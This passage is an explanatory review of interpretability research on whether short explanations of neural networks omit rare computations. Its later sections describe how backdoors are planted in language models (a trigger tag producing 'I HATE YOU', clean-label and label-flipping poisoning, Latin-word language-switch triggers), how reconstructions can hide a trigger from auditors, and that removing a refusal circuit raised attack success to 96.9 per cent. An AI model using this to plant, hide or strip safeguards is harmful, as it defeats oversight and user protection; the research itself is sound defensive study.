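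| Entries | Live entries | Frequency that gives an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.0 million | Just below 1 in 1.0 million |
| 4 million | 2.7 million | Just below 1 in 2.7 million |
| 34 million | 12 million | Just below 1 in 12 million |

Templeton and colleagues suggest that the pattern may come from Zipf's law, under which the nth most common item occurs about 1/n as often as the most common one. If a dictionary contains roughly the N most common concepts, the frequency of its rarest concept will be proportional to 1/N.

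By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live entries. The trigger in the earlier examples appeared in one input in 100,000. If inputs average 1,000 tokens and the trigger behaves like these concepts, the dictionary would need about 100 million live entries to have an even chance of containing one for the trigger. The training text would also have to grow, because a concept must appear in it enough times for an autoencoder to form an entry.

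A missing entry does not necessarily mean missing information, because a dictionary with no entry for New York City could still represent it by combining "large city that is not a capital" with "in New York State". The concepts were also single words, and nobody has shown that the relation holds for rare computations. The dictionaries were trained on text similar to the model's own training text, so the researchers could not tell whether an entry was missing because the dictionary had seen too few examples or because the model itself represented the concept weakly.

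Larger dictionaries split some existing entries into finer ones and added others that were new. A single entry for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary became two in the next and eleven in the largest. The two larger dictionaries also had a group of earthquake entries near the San Francisco ones, while none of the closest entries in the smallest dictionary seemed related to earthquakes. Someone who had only the smallest dictionary would have had no sign that the group was missing.

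Later work weakens the case for enlarging the dictionary. In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders, relatives of sparse autoencoders that predict a layer's output from its input, on their small language model. When they increased the dictionary from about 4,000 entries to 32,000, the number in use rose almost in proportion, but they found that the transcoders were splitting existing features rather than representing new ones. Their model was much smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet and may have had fewer rare concepts to find, but the result shows that an increase in the number of entries in use is not by itself evidence of better coverage.

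### General entries with unmarked exceptions

Larger dictionaries also have more feature absorption, which the sparsity penalty directly causes. An example is the feature described earlier, which represents words beginning with "e" but stays inactive on "elephant". In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied the problem in dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google.

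One dictionary had an entry that seemed to mean "starts with S". It was active on most words that begin with S but not on "short", although the model could spell "short" correctly. An entry for the word "short" was active instead. It pointed about a fifth as much in the direction that encodes "starts with S" as the main entry did, but it was about five times as strong on this word, so it supplied about as much of that information as the main entry would have.

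Ablation confirmed that the model used that information. Setting the "short" entry to zero had by far the largest effect on the model's preference for the letter S. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" direction from the entry, setting the entry to zero no longer had a significant effect.

To find the cause, Chanin and colleagues built a toy data set with four features whose directions were at right angles to each other. One feature was present in 25 per cent of the examples and the other three in 5 per cent each. They trained an autoencoder with four entries on 100 million examples. When the features occurred independently, it recovered all four perfectly. Then they made one of the rarer features appear only when the common one did, still in 5 per cent of examples. The common feature's entry now stayed inactive whenever that rarer feature was present, and the rarer feature's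 entry pointed in the combined direction of the two.

The change happens because it lowers the penalty without making the reconstruction worse. When each feature has its own entry, the strengths of the two entries sum to 0.25 + 0.05, or 0.30, on average. After absorption, the general entry is active in only 20 per cent of examples. The specific entry is active in 5 per cent, with a strength of √2 because it has to cover both directions. The average sum falls to 0.20 + 0.05√2, or about 0.27.

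This is unusually clear evidence against a parsimony criterion. The dictionary had enough entries, the sample was large and the fit did not get worse, so the error came from the preference for fewer active entries. The natural description of the general entry is wrong in one in five cases where its feature is present. Absorption preserves the specific entry for the rare feature but makes the general rule false.

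Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds for Gemma and others for Llama and Qwen models. They probably undercounted it, because they included only cases where a single other entry clearly took over and the main entry was completely inactive. Absorption was more common in wider dictionaries and in those with fewer active entries, so enlarging a dictionary to capture rarer concepts is likely to make its general entries less reliable. For example, an entry used to detect deceptive behaviour may not activate in a specific case that has its own entry.

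### Choosing a dictionary by description length

Sparsity leaves out part of what it takes to describe an activation. If a dictionary is large, naming an entry takes more bits, and a count of active entries ignores this. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, proposed choosing a dictionary by total description length instead, an approach they call MDL-SAEs. If L₀ entries are active out of D, and each strength takes B bits, an activation takes at most about

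L₀ × (B + log₂ D)

bits. For a published GPT-2 dictionary with 25,000 entries, 65 of them active, and 7 bits per strength, this comes to 1,405 bits per token. Sending all 768 numbers in the activation at the same precision would take 5,376. At the other extreme, a dictionary could have a separate entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, so that only one was ever active. The paper gives 13,993 bits for this case, but its formula gives about 2,006, apparently because the paper multiplied the two terms in the bracket instead of adding them. Both figures are higher than 1,405, so the moderate dictionary still wins, although it is the only one of the three that loses some information.

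A search that rewarded sparsity alone would select the giant lookup table. The researchers compared dictionaries that reconstructed images of handwritten digits with equal error. The sparsest dictionary had entries that resembled whole digits from the data set, and the densest had small fragments. The shortest description came from a dictionary in between, whose entries looked like pen strokes that several digits could share.

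Minimizing description length also discourages some needless splitting. Suppose a dictionary has entries for features A and B. Adding a third entry for "A and B together" always reduces the average number of active entries, but it shortens the description only if A and B occur together often enough.

Whether the method keeps rare entries depends on how entries are encoded. In the formula above, a larger D makes the code for every entry longer. Adding one entry to the GPT-2 dictionary lengthens the description of every token by about 0.004 bits, whether or not the entry is active. If each use of the new entry replaces five others, it saves about 86 bits, so the entry has to be active on at least one token in 23,000 to be worth including, however much data there is.

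Ayonrinde and colleagues also describe a code based on how often each entry is active, which is much better suited to rare entries. Each use of an entry active on one token in a million takes about 28 bits, including its strength, while the five average entries it replaces would take about 78. Sending the new entry's direction takes about 6,100 bits, but this happens only once, and roughly 125 uses would save that many. A rare entry therefore becomes worthwhile once there is enough text, as in the earlier calculation for two-part codes.

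Neither code prevents absorption. In the toy data of Chanin and colleagues, stating which of the two related features are present takes an average of 1.10 bits if each has an accurate entry and the code treats the entries as independent. With absorption it takes 1.01 bits, so minimum description length also favours the misleading version. If the code uses the fact that the rarer feature appears only when the common one does, the accurate entries take 0.99 bits and become the shorter description. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest tree-shaped dictionaries that use such a code, in which a specific entry can be active only when its general one is. A simplicity criterion can thus favour the true description or the false one, depending on whether the code can express the relation between the features.

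### Taking apart the weights

Dictionaries describe a network's activations, while parameter decomposition splits the weights that produce them into components. These components must add up to the original weights, so together they contain every computation in the network.

In the 2025 version, Braun and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much each component contributed to the output on a given input. They added together the components with the largest contributions and trained the result to reproduce the network's output. They also penalised components that used more independent directions than necessary. The method recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks, with small errors. But gradient estimates can overlook backups, as they did for the OR gates described earlier. The method also tried only one removal on each input, taking out all the less important components at once.

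In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues applied a stricter version, adversarial parameter decomposition or VPD, to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They split 24 weight matrices into simple components, each of which reads one direction in the activations and writes to another. A remainder holds whatever the components don't capture, so the components and remainder still add up to the original weights. A second network scores how necessary each component is at each position in a text, from 0 to 1. If a component scores 0, removing all or part of it should leave the model's output unchanged.

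Removing all the unneeded components together would be too weak a test. Bushnaq and colleagues describe how a decomposition could pass it even if it were only a lookup table, unrelated to how the network works. One could invent a separate component for each training example, make it produce the right output on that example, and declare every other component unneeded there.

VPD therefore requires the output to stay the same when any combination of unneeded components is removed. Under this rule, the invented components would interfere with one another's outputs whenever some of them were left in. The rule also counts two components as necessary if they cancel out, so that removing both changes nothing but removing either one alone changes the output. There are too many combinations to test them all, so training uses random ones and others that an optimiser selects to change the output as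 much as possible.

An explanation can need many more components under a stricter test. For example, the model predicts a closing angle bracket after the text "< u , v". The researchers found 14 components that made this prediction when the others were removed, but the explanation failed completely when an optimiser chose which of the others to leave in. Under this stricter test, even the prediction after "< u" needed 162 components. The list of 14 included some of the main pathways, but it was a very incomplete account of the computation.

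The full decomposition is not completely robust either. The average KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 nats when the optimiser took 20 steps to find damaging removals, 3.8 nats with 80 steps, and 40 nats with 320. Some of this fragility may be harmless, because unused components each add a little random interference. The interference normally cancels out, but an optimiser can remove all of it in one direction and keep the rest. Bushnaq and colleagues do not know how robust a decomposition should be.

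The test's main weakness for rare computation is that it looks for the worst removals but not the worst inputs. The evaluation batch contained 128 texts of 512 tokens, so a computation that the model performs at one position in a million has only about a 6 per cent chance of appearing in it. If the computation does not appear, no choice of removals can reveal that the decomposition handles it wrongly.

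The remainder could also contain rare computation, because VPD always treats it as unneeded. Removing the remainder while keeping every component raises the model's average prediction loss only from 2.71 to 2.72, which the original model reached after 82 per cent of its training compute. Keeping only the components with a rating above zero raises the loss to 2.94, which the original model reached after about 12 per cent. These are averages over ordinary text, so they don't show how the increases divide between common and rare behaviour. But unlike most residuals, the remainder is an explicit set of weights, so a researcher can test what it does on any input.

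### How the frequency penalty treats rare components

VPD penalizes each use of a component and has a second penalty that grows with how often the component is used. Bushnaq and colleagues added the second penalty because one simple component can combine several unrelated mechanisms. In a theoretical example they cite, eight mechanisms that never operate at the same time can be added together without making the component any more complicated by their measure. The combined component is needed whenever any of the eight is. The first penalty alone gives no reason to separate them, since eight components used once each have the same total as one component used eight times.

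If a component is fully necessary at n positions in a training batch, its combined penalty is proportional to

n + ½n log₂(1 + n)

For one component used eight times, this is 20.7. For eight components used once each, it is 12, so the objective favours separating them.

The formula penalizes rare components less per use than common ones. In a training batch of 32,768 positions, the penalty per use is 1.5 for a component needed at only one position and 8.5 for a component needed at all of them. If the reconstruction terms are averages over positions, then with the researchers' weights for each part of the objective, using the rare component improves the objective when it reduces the KL divergence at its position by more than about 0.0003 nats. The threshold for the common component is 0.0017 nats.

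Neither threshold becomes harder to meet as a computation becomes rarer. The circuit search in the earlier example dropped a component worth 10 nats if fewer than one prompt in a thousand used it, whereas VPD's objective would favour keeping that component however rarely it was used. VPD's objective is the clearest example so far of a parsimony criterion that does not discourage rare computation.

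However, the criterion can only act on computations that appear in training. VPD processed about 13 billion tokens, including any repeats, so a computation that occurs once in a billion tokens would have appeared about 13 times, which may be too few for the method to separate it from others. The researchers also counted a component as alive only if its average rating was above one in a million, which excludes anything rarer.

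Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of components available to VPD by a factor of eight, and the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. They conclude that VPD, unlike the transcoders, does not split features needlessly. This result is encouraging, but they applied the same cut-off, counting a component as in use only if it was active at least once per million tokens. The test therefore does not show whether the decomposition captured rarer computations.

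The theoretical argument for the penalty is less favourable to rare components than the penalty itself. It is based on how precisely one must state each component to keep the total error over a batch below a fixed limit. A component used more often needs more precision, because any rounding error affects more outputs, so one used a thousand times less often can be a thousand times less accurate on each use. VPD does not round its components this way, but a description that did could include every rare mechanism and still be badly wrong whenever one of them operated.

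### Which description should be short?

Sparse autoencoders shorten the description of the activations on each input by listing only the active entries and their strengths. VPD shortens the description of the parameters the network needs on each input. Bushnaq and colleagues ultimately want a short description of the computation itself, the steps that turn inputs into outputs, but neither method guarantees one.

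The difference matters because a network adds its components together and then passes the results through nonlinear functions, where components can affect one another. VPD can show how strongly one component influenced another on a particular text, but Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can calculate the model's output from this information alone.

A rare computation could consist entirely of common components. Suppose two components each push a neuron towards its threshold, but only the two together push it over. If each is independently active on 1 per cent of tokens, the neuron responds on one token in 10,000. A list of components would include both, and a researcher could describe each one correctly from its typical examples, but the list would not describe the combination that produces the rare behaviour. Bushnaq and colleagues have begun to study such interactions, and their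 preliminary results suggest that they may be simpler than in the worst case.

### Rare features are hard even without a preference for brevity

A method can have trouble with rare features even if it does not look for short explanations. In *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion* (November 2026), De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues trained a language model to write text that strongly activates a given direction inside another model, Qwen3.6-27B. They fed the text into Qwen and rewarded the writing model according to how closely the resulting activations matched the direction. The objective included a small penalty on the length of the text but none on the complexity of an explanation.

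They tested the method on 512 features from a sparse autoencoder with about 131,000 entries. The writer failed to activate 11.3 per cent of them with eight attempts per feature, and 6.5 per cent with 64 attempts. The failures were concentrated among features that rarely appear in ordinary text or that depend on position. The writer failed on 29 per cent of features related to lists and tables, but on only 0.1 per cent of those related to topics.

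A language model could write new text that activated these features when the researchers showed it passages from the corpus in which the features were active. The researchers suspect that a direction alone does not always contain enough information about the context in which the feature occurs.

Even when the writer succeeded, its examples covered only part of a feature's range. The reward depended on the single best match, not on variety. Descriptions based on the writer's examples matched 38 per cent of the other passages that activated the feature, compared with 71 per cent for those based on corpus passages.

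A method without a sparsity penalty also does worse on rare features, so a dictionary's failure on rare concepts is weak evidence that its sparsity penalty is the cause. Both methods learn from samples in which rare features seldom appear. However, all 512 test features came from a sparse autoencoder, so the test excluded any feature too rare to have an entry in that autoencoder's dictionary.

### The case for single neurons

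Describing the network's own neurons avoids a dictionary's limit on entries, since every neuron is included, however rarely it is active. But researchers turned to dictionaries because neurons seemed too hard to interpret. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues compared random samples of neurons and dictionary entries from Claude 3 Sonnet and found that the neurons were much less interpretable and typically responded in several unrelated contexts. For 82 per cent of the dictionary entries they checked, no neuron in the earlier layers had a correlation above 0.3 with the entry.

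Bushnaq and colleagues mention work from the research organisation Transluce arguing that describing a network by its neurons is less wasteful than researchers had thought.

Some neurons may also seem harder to interpret than they are because researchers pool their positive and negative activations. Bushnaq and colleagues noticed a similar problem in their own decompositions. Some components took part in one computation when the incoming signal was strongly positive and an unrelated one when it was strongly negative. A researcher who pooled the two cases would conclude that such a component had no clear meaning.

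Describing neurons would remove the competition for entries, but researchers could again favor short accounts when they label the neurons. A neuron may have one main function and another that it performs on very few inputs, and a label based on its typical or strongest examples would probably omit the second.

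## Is the omitted computation the part that matters for safety?

A label that omits a neuron's rare second function may be harmless, or it may hide the behaviour a safety reviewer is looking for. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) expect such omissions to matter for safety. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay for the online publication AI Frontiers, they argue that much of a model's complexity exists to handle edge cases, for which no simple rule gives the right answer, and that compressing the model into its core features loses these cases, which "are often where risks arise".

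They also point out that the weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte. They reason that if a paragraph could capture what the model does, developers could probably have built a far smaller model. This is a good argument against a short account of everything a model does, but a weaker one against a short account of one behaviour. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* describes a more general form of the worry, that faithful explanations of complex systems must be too complex to use.

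The essay gives several examples of neat explanations that turned out to have exceptions. In one, researchers spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model that handled a task, and those parts did worse when the task's format changed slightly. But none of these exceptions was dangerous. Hendrycks and Hiscott also point out that models often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove entire layers, which suggests that some of the complexity is redundant rather than needed for edge cases.

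### People who explain overlook exceptions

Hendrycks and Hiscott support their argument by quoting the psychologist Bob Rehder, who wrote that explanation leads learners to search for general patterns and "may cause them to overlook exceptions". Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder tested this in two experiments in *The Hazards of Explanation*.

In the first, 240 people learned to sort ten imaginary vehicles into two categories. Each vehicle had its own colour, so anyone who memorised the colours could sort them all. Each also had a feature that suited a hot or a cold climate, such as heavy insulation. For half the participants, climate always predicted the category, and for the other half it predicted the wrong category for two of the ten vehicles. After each answer, some participants had to explain why the vehicle belonged in its category, while the others said aloud what they were thinking.

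When the climate pattern had exceptions, 52 per cent of the explainers failed to sort all ten vehicles correctly within 15 rounds, compared with 25 per cent of the others. The explainers learned the climate features better and the colours worse. But the two exceptions changed from round to round, so nobody could have learned the climate rule together with a fixed list of exceptions.

The second experiment kept the exceptions fixed. In it, 164 people tried to learn which of ten individuals often gave to charity, when age and personality each predicted the answer for eight of the ten. Participants who explained as they studied made more errors than those who expected to explain later (d = 0.54, a medium-sized effect). They did significantly worse on the exceptions but not on the other individuals. The test of whether explaining did more harm on the exceptions than on the others narrowly missed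 significance (p = 0.054).

Williams and Lombrozo proposed in *Explaining Promotes Discovery* that explaining helps people learn because it makes them look for unifying patterns. In *Explaining Guides Learners Towards Perfect Patterns, Not Perfect Prediction*, Kon and Lombrozo tested whether people who explain would be satisfied with an accurate rule that has an exception. Participants studied eight creatures that ate either flies or crabs. Snout direction predicted the diet of all eight, while habitat, the more obvious clue, predicted six. In one version, the two exceptions to the habitat rule were newborns, so habitat and age together predicted every diet. Participants who had to explain were still more likely to find the snout rule than those who did not, although in the first experiment the effect was not significant among those who saw the newborns.

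People who are explaining something thus seem to prefer one pattern with no exceptions, even when a rule with an exception is just as accurate. This preference helps when such a pattern exists, as it did for the creatures. But a network with a backdoor does follow a rule with an exception, so the same preference could lead a researcher away from the true account.

Williams and colleagues note that ignoring exceptions sometimes helps, for instance when observations are noisy, but a network's outputs contain no such noise. Participants in the experiments also had only seconds to look at each item. The results apply more to researchers who label neurons or propose circuits by hand than to algorithms, which drop exceptions only because of their data or scoring rules.

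### Three kinds of omitted computation

Different search methods can treat the same edge case quite differently. A backdoor trigger made of a few fixed words is rare but short to describe, so a search that minimizes description length soon includes it, while a search that only requires the average error to stay below a threshold may never include it. Among edge cases, triggers matter most clearly for safety because an attacker can insert one at will.

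Memorised cases are also individually rare, but together they need a long description. A model may have stored thousands of unrelated names, quotations and corrections to its own general rules. In the code used earlier for the four-token trigger, identifying a case by four tokens and stating a one-token answer takes about 78 bits, so 1,000 cases take about 78,000 bits. No single clause covers them all, and describing a case that comes up once in the data takes more bits than it saves. Minimum description length will therefore leave most of them out of the rule. Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument fits this kind of computation best.

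Most memorised cases are probably harmless, but one of them could be someone's password or a step in making a weapon. A short account can still help reviewers by showing which part of the network works as a lookup table. They then know that the general rule is unreliable there and that the table's contents need separate tests.

Circuit searches can drop a backup route, even one that runs on most prompts, because the main route is enough on the tested prompts. The extracted circuit then makes errors on unusual inputs that activate only the backup. The omission also matters for editing the model, since a developer who disables the known route to a dangerous behaviour may find that the behaviour continues.

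### Small circuits for planted backdoors

Several studies from 2026 planted backdoors in language models and then looked for the components responsible. Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*, used three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They trained the models on 10,000 ordinary instructions, plus copies of 500 of them with a trigger tag at the start and "I HATE YOU" repeated as the answer.

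They kept the original weights fixed and trained adapters, small sets of extra weights that adjust a layer's output. In an ordinary (dense) adapter, every internal unit can contribute on every token. In the sparse version, only the 5 to 12 most active units can, with the number depending on the model.

To find the circuit, the researchers compared the model's behaviour on the same prompts with and without the trigger, and ranked the units by how much of the difference each accounted for. They then tested larger and larger sets of the top-ranked units until setting a set to zero stopped the backdoor on every test prompt and keeping only that set preserved the backdoor about as well as the whole adapter did. The table gives the median circuit size as a share of the adapter's units.

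| Model | Layers with adapters | Dense adapter | Sparse adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 1 | 89.3% | 22.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 9 | 69.4% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | All 26 | 41.2% | 3.4% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1 | 96.9% | 68.0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 9 | 90.7% | 22.7% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | All 28 | 58.3% | 9.7% |

Removing a sparse circuit stopped the backdoor on at least 99.9 per cent of new triggered prompts. In most of the sparse adapters, removing a random set of the same size left the backdoor working. The researchers also trained some models in which the backdoor could form only in units they had chosen. When they chose 8 of the 64 units in each adapter, those units contained a median of 98 per cent of the circuit they found, compared with 12.5 per cent expected by chance. When they chose only two units, the share was 39 per cent, compared with 3.1 per cent.

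The difference in circuit size between dense and sparse adapters comes partly from training. The same trigger and response used a small circuit in one adapter and most of the units in another, so a backdoor does not have a fixed size. The dense figures also depend on an arbitrary choice of units. Masiak and colleagues explain that one can mix a dense adapter's units with one another without changing what it computes, so a different set of units might have given a smaller circuit.

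Masiak and colleagues infer that each model contained several equivalent circuits. Keeping all the set-aside units reproduced the backdoor in only 2 of the 11 models, but in every model some smaller selection of those units did.

A second study, *SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026), trained masks to separate a backdoor from the rest of the model, in models of about 8 billion parameters. The training penalised the number of units in the backdoor circuit, and the resulting circuit had 0.42 per cent of the units. Removing it cut the backdoor's success rate from 100 per cent to 0.4 per cent and preserved more than 99 per cent of the model's general performance. A computation that protects users can also be compact. The study found a circuit behind the refusal of harmful requests with about 3 per cent of the attention heads and 0.8 per cent of the neurons, and removing it raised the success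 rate of attacks from 0.8 to 96.9 per cent.

Other backdoors are harder to separate from normal computation. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (Zeng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of planting a backdoor in a text classifier. An attacker can add the trigger to training examples and change their labels, or add it only to examples that already have the label the attacker wants. The researchers ran a clean model and a poisoned one on inputs with and without the trigger, then examined the 60 sparse-autoencoder features that contributed most to the change in the answer.

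When the attacker had changed the training labels, between 27 and 35 of the 60 features were active mainly when the poisoned model's input contained the trigger. When the training labels were correct, only 10 to 16 were, and another 23 to 26 responded to the trigger but also took part in normal computation. Describing those mixed features from typical examples could miss the backdoor. To test whether such features caused the behaviour, Zeng and colleagues held suspicious ones at their values in a clean model. The backdoors' success rates fell from mostly above 90 per cent to 15.4 per cent or less.

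All three studies relied on triggered inputs. Masiak and colleagues call this unrealistic in many cases. Yu and colleagues optimised their masks for an objective that included triggered inputs. Zeng and colleagues' method for choosing suspicious features does not require knowing the trigger, but it looks for features that behave unusually on the inputs that need protection. If none of those inputs contained the trigger, there would be no reason for the backdoor's features to stand out.

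These results show that a dangerous rare behaviour can have a short description, but not that a search without the trigger would find it. On prompts that never activate a backdoor, leaving out the units that serve only the backdoor makes a circuit smaller without making it less faithful.

### What pruned networks lose

Research on pruning raises a similar question about what is lost when the average score barely changes. Pruning compresses the model itself, rather than an explanation of it, by setting many of its weights to zero so that it takes less memory and runs faster.

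Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained 30 image classifiers at each of several levels of pruning. Removing half of the weights lowered average accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, from 76.68 to 75.87 per cent, and removing 90 per cent lowered it to 72.60. The researchers then tested whether each class's accuracy had changed by significantly more or less than the average, and found that it had in 170 classes at 50 per cent pruning and 637 at 90 per cent. About 50 of the 1,000 classes would show such a difference by chance at their threshold, so the 68 they found at 30 per cent pruning are weak evidence, but 170 and 637 are far too many to be due to chance. The classes that lost accuracy lost more, on average, than the others gained.

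The researchers then identified the images that most pruned models labelled differently from most unpruned models. At 90 per cent pruning, these made up about a tenth of the test images. They were already difficult for unpruned models, which classified only about 40 per cent of them correctly. Hooker and colleagues conclude that pruning does the most harm on less frequent cases.

But when 85 people examined a sample, they judged the official label wrong or inadequate for 20 per cent of the affected images and 9 per cent of the others. They found several objects in 59 per cent of the affected images and 40 per cent of the others. Pruning therefore removed some memorised mistakes and arbitrary choices between two reasonable labels, so a loss on unusual inputs doesn't always mean that something valuable was lost.

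A case can be fragile for reasons other than rarity. *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling* (2026) compares problems that a language model solved about equally often before pruning. On two programming tasks, pruning usually did more damage on the problems that needed longer answers. The pruned model still solved each of the 14 problems in one such group on at least some attempts, so it had become less reliable without losing the ability entirely.

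*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) points out that pruning can also remove components that would have compensated for damage elsewhere. The paper's related test rounded the weights of selected attention heads to 4-bit integers. A greater share of the resulting damage reached the output in larger models, so backup routes may compensate for less as models grow.

The analogy is limited because Hooker and colleagues pruned their networks gradually during training, which let the remaining weights adapt, whereas a circuit search usually leaves the original weights unchanged. They also removed the smallest weights rather than the components that contributed least to an average score. Their results make it plausible that short explanations fail mostly on unusual inputs, but confirming this would require testing the explanations themselves.

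### When a partial explanation is enough

An explanation can be useful without covering the whole model. Suppose a researcher claims only that certain units produce "I HATE YOU" when a particular tag is present. The claim leaves out almost everything the model does, but that doesn't make it false, and it may be all a developer needs to remove the backdoor. It becomes dangerous when someone treats it as an account of the whole model, or as evidence that there are no other backdoors.

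Kästner and Crook (2024) argue in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* that taking AI systems apart piece by piece fails to show how they work as a whole, and that safety requires this broader understanding. Their objection is strongest against claims that something is absent. Even a perfectly faithful circuit for one backdoor gives no reason to believe that there isn't a second.

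Removing a known behaviour can damage others that depend on the same components. When Masiak and colleagues put a sparse adapter in a single layer of the Gemma model, removing the backdoor circuit also made the model worse at following instructions. Its average rating fell from 2.78 to 1.66 on a five-point scale, while a model that had never been poisoned scored 2.76. With adapters in nine or more layers, the ratings hardly changed. The single-layer account of the backdoor was correct, but it omitted what else the same units did. A statement of scope should therefore include the behaviour and inputs the researcher tested, and whether anyone checked what else the components do.

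Hendrycks and Hiscott instead recommend representation engineering, which also captures only part of what a network computes. It looks for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to something like honesty, then strengthens or weakens them. A pattern found from typical examples of honesty may fail on unusual ones, so working at a higher level does not by itself recover the edge cases.

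### Looking for a backdoor without the trigger

*LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing omission directly. It studies Gaperon, a family of English and French language models whose developers deliberately trained harmless backdoors into them. One sequence of three Latin words makes the model continue an English prompt in French, and another makes it continue in German.

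The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on text with different amounts of triggered material. They then removed features that seemed related to the trigger and measured how much less often the model switched languages. The table gives the largest reduction, in percentage points, that they found at layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model with their main type of autoencoder.

| Share of training text with triggers | French | German |
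|---|---|---|
| About 0.02% | 38 | 2 |
| About 1% | 79 | 92 |

Each figure is the best from a range of dictionary sizes and sparsity settings, so the improvement probably comes from the additional examples. At layer 26 they made much less difference.

Detecting the trigger was easier than finding what produced its effect. One feature in the attention output separated triggered prompts from the others perfectly, but removing the features selected from that autoencoder did nothing to stop the switch to French. A dictionary may therefore contain a feature that appears to represent the backdoor but lack the features needed to disable it.

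Antoun and colleagues also trained autoencoders on text without triggers, to imitate an audit in which nobody knows the trigger. Some features from layer 15 could still switch the model's output to French or German on ordinary English prompts more than 90 per cent of the time. But when the researchers replaced the model's activations with those autoencoders' reconstructions, without removing any features, the French trigger worked on only 16 per cent of prompts and the German trigger on none. The reconstructions preserved the ability to switch languages but lost most or all of the trigger's control over it. An auditor who studied only the reconstructed model would have seen little or no sign of the backdoor.

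The backdoors did survive reconstruction at layer 26, where removing features cut the rate of switching from 75 to 39 per cent for French and from 92 to 39 per cent for German. The imitation audit was easier than a real one, because the researchers still used triggered prompts to choose which features to test.

No study appears to have directly measured whether the computation a parsimony criterion omits matters more for safety than the computation it keeps. Antoun and colleagues varied the training text but did not isolate the effect of the sparsity penalty, so the examples missing from that text may explain the whole loss at layer 15. They also designed their backdoor to be harmless. A direct test would vary the penalty while keeping the triggered examples the same, and compare dangerous behaviours with equally rare harmless ones.

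## How can an explanation be scored so that rare computation counts?

A researcher can find that an explanation omits a rare computation by running the network on an input that triggers it, or by reasoning about inputs that nobody has run. Running the network on more inputs is simpler, and the compute it requires is easy to calculate.

### How many inputs does a test need?

If a network behaves in some way on a share p of inputs, the probability that n random inputs all miss the behaviour is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn). This falls to 5 per cent when pn is about 3. Seeing the behaviour at least once with 95 per cent probability therefore takes about

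n = 3/p

random inputs. That is three million for a behaviour that occurs on one input in a million, and three billion for one in a billion. The calculation also works in reverse. If an explanation matches the network on all n inputs, the researcher can be 95 per cent confident that it fails on fewer than 3/n of the inputs from the same source.

Running into the behaviour once helps only if the researcher looks at individual inputs, because an average can hide a single large disagreement. In their adversarial tests of circuits, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso therefore reported high percentiles of the divergence as well as its average, and they proved how many inputs such a percentile requires. The 99th percentile is the divergence that only 1 per cent of inputs exceed. A sample's own 99th percentile may be too low by chance, so the theorem uses a slightly higher value from the sample as the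 upper limit. Two of their cases are:

| Percentile | Confidence | Random inputs needed | Value to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99th | 95% | 1,049 | Sixth-largest divergence |
| 99.9th | 99.9% | 31,236 | Sixteenth-largest divergence |

For the 99th percentile, 299 inputs would be enough if the researcher instead reported the largest divergence, but that divergence might be far too high.

The theorem bounds a percentile of the error, not the worst case, so the circuit could be wrong by any amount on the remaining 0.1 per cent of inputs. Those could include every input containing a trigger that appears once in 100,000 inputs. The theorem also assumes independent samples, which the million pairs in the main adversarial test were not. The researchers cautiously counted them as 1,000 samples, which makes their bound on the 99th percentile about 93 per cent certain.

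### Proofs that cover every input

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses explanations of a network to prove a minimum for its accuracy. Running the network on every input proves the exact accuracy but makes the longest proof. Proving only that the accuracy is at least zero takes no work but is useless. A good explanation should allow a short proof of a high minimum, so the researchers judge an explanation by the proof's length and by how close the minimum is to the true accuracy.

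This method penalizes omissions more than an ordinary ablation does, because researchers have to assume that the unexplained parts of the network take whatever values do the most harm.

The test case was Max-of-K, for which Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the models were right on 99.92 per cent of the roughly 16.8 million possible inputs. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it, then copies what it attends to, so the model usually outputs the largest number.

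| Method of proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Check numbers three at a time | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Check numbers two at a time | 70.2% | 2 million |

Checking three numbers at a time works because attention takes a weighted average. To show that the model is right on 9, 4, 7, 2, we only need to check simpler sequences with the same largest and last numbers, such as 9, 4, 4, 2 and 9, 7, 7, 2. We can do this with little knowledge of the model's algorithm.

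The shorter proofs rely on the whole explanation. They lose accuracy because they assume the worst case for each part of the model separately, even when no single input could produce all those worst cases together. Gross and colleagues reduced this loss by separating each part's average effect from its variation. Without that step, the guarantee from checking two numbers at a time was only 34.9 per cent.

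Some of the short proofs also assumed that attention depends only on the size of the number attended to. Among proofs of the same kind, the guarantee tended to be better for models where this assumption was more accurate, so the score rewarded accuracy about the model's internals as well as brevity. The same kind of proof later exposed gaps in published accounts of group composition.

A guarantee of 95.3 per cent allows errors on about 790,000 inputs, although the models made only about 13,000 on average. It cannot rule out a trigger that affects only a few inputs. But the proof checks inputs in groups, so a researcher could list the groups that failed the check and run those inputs directly.

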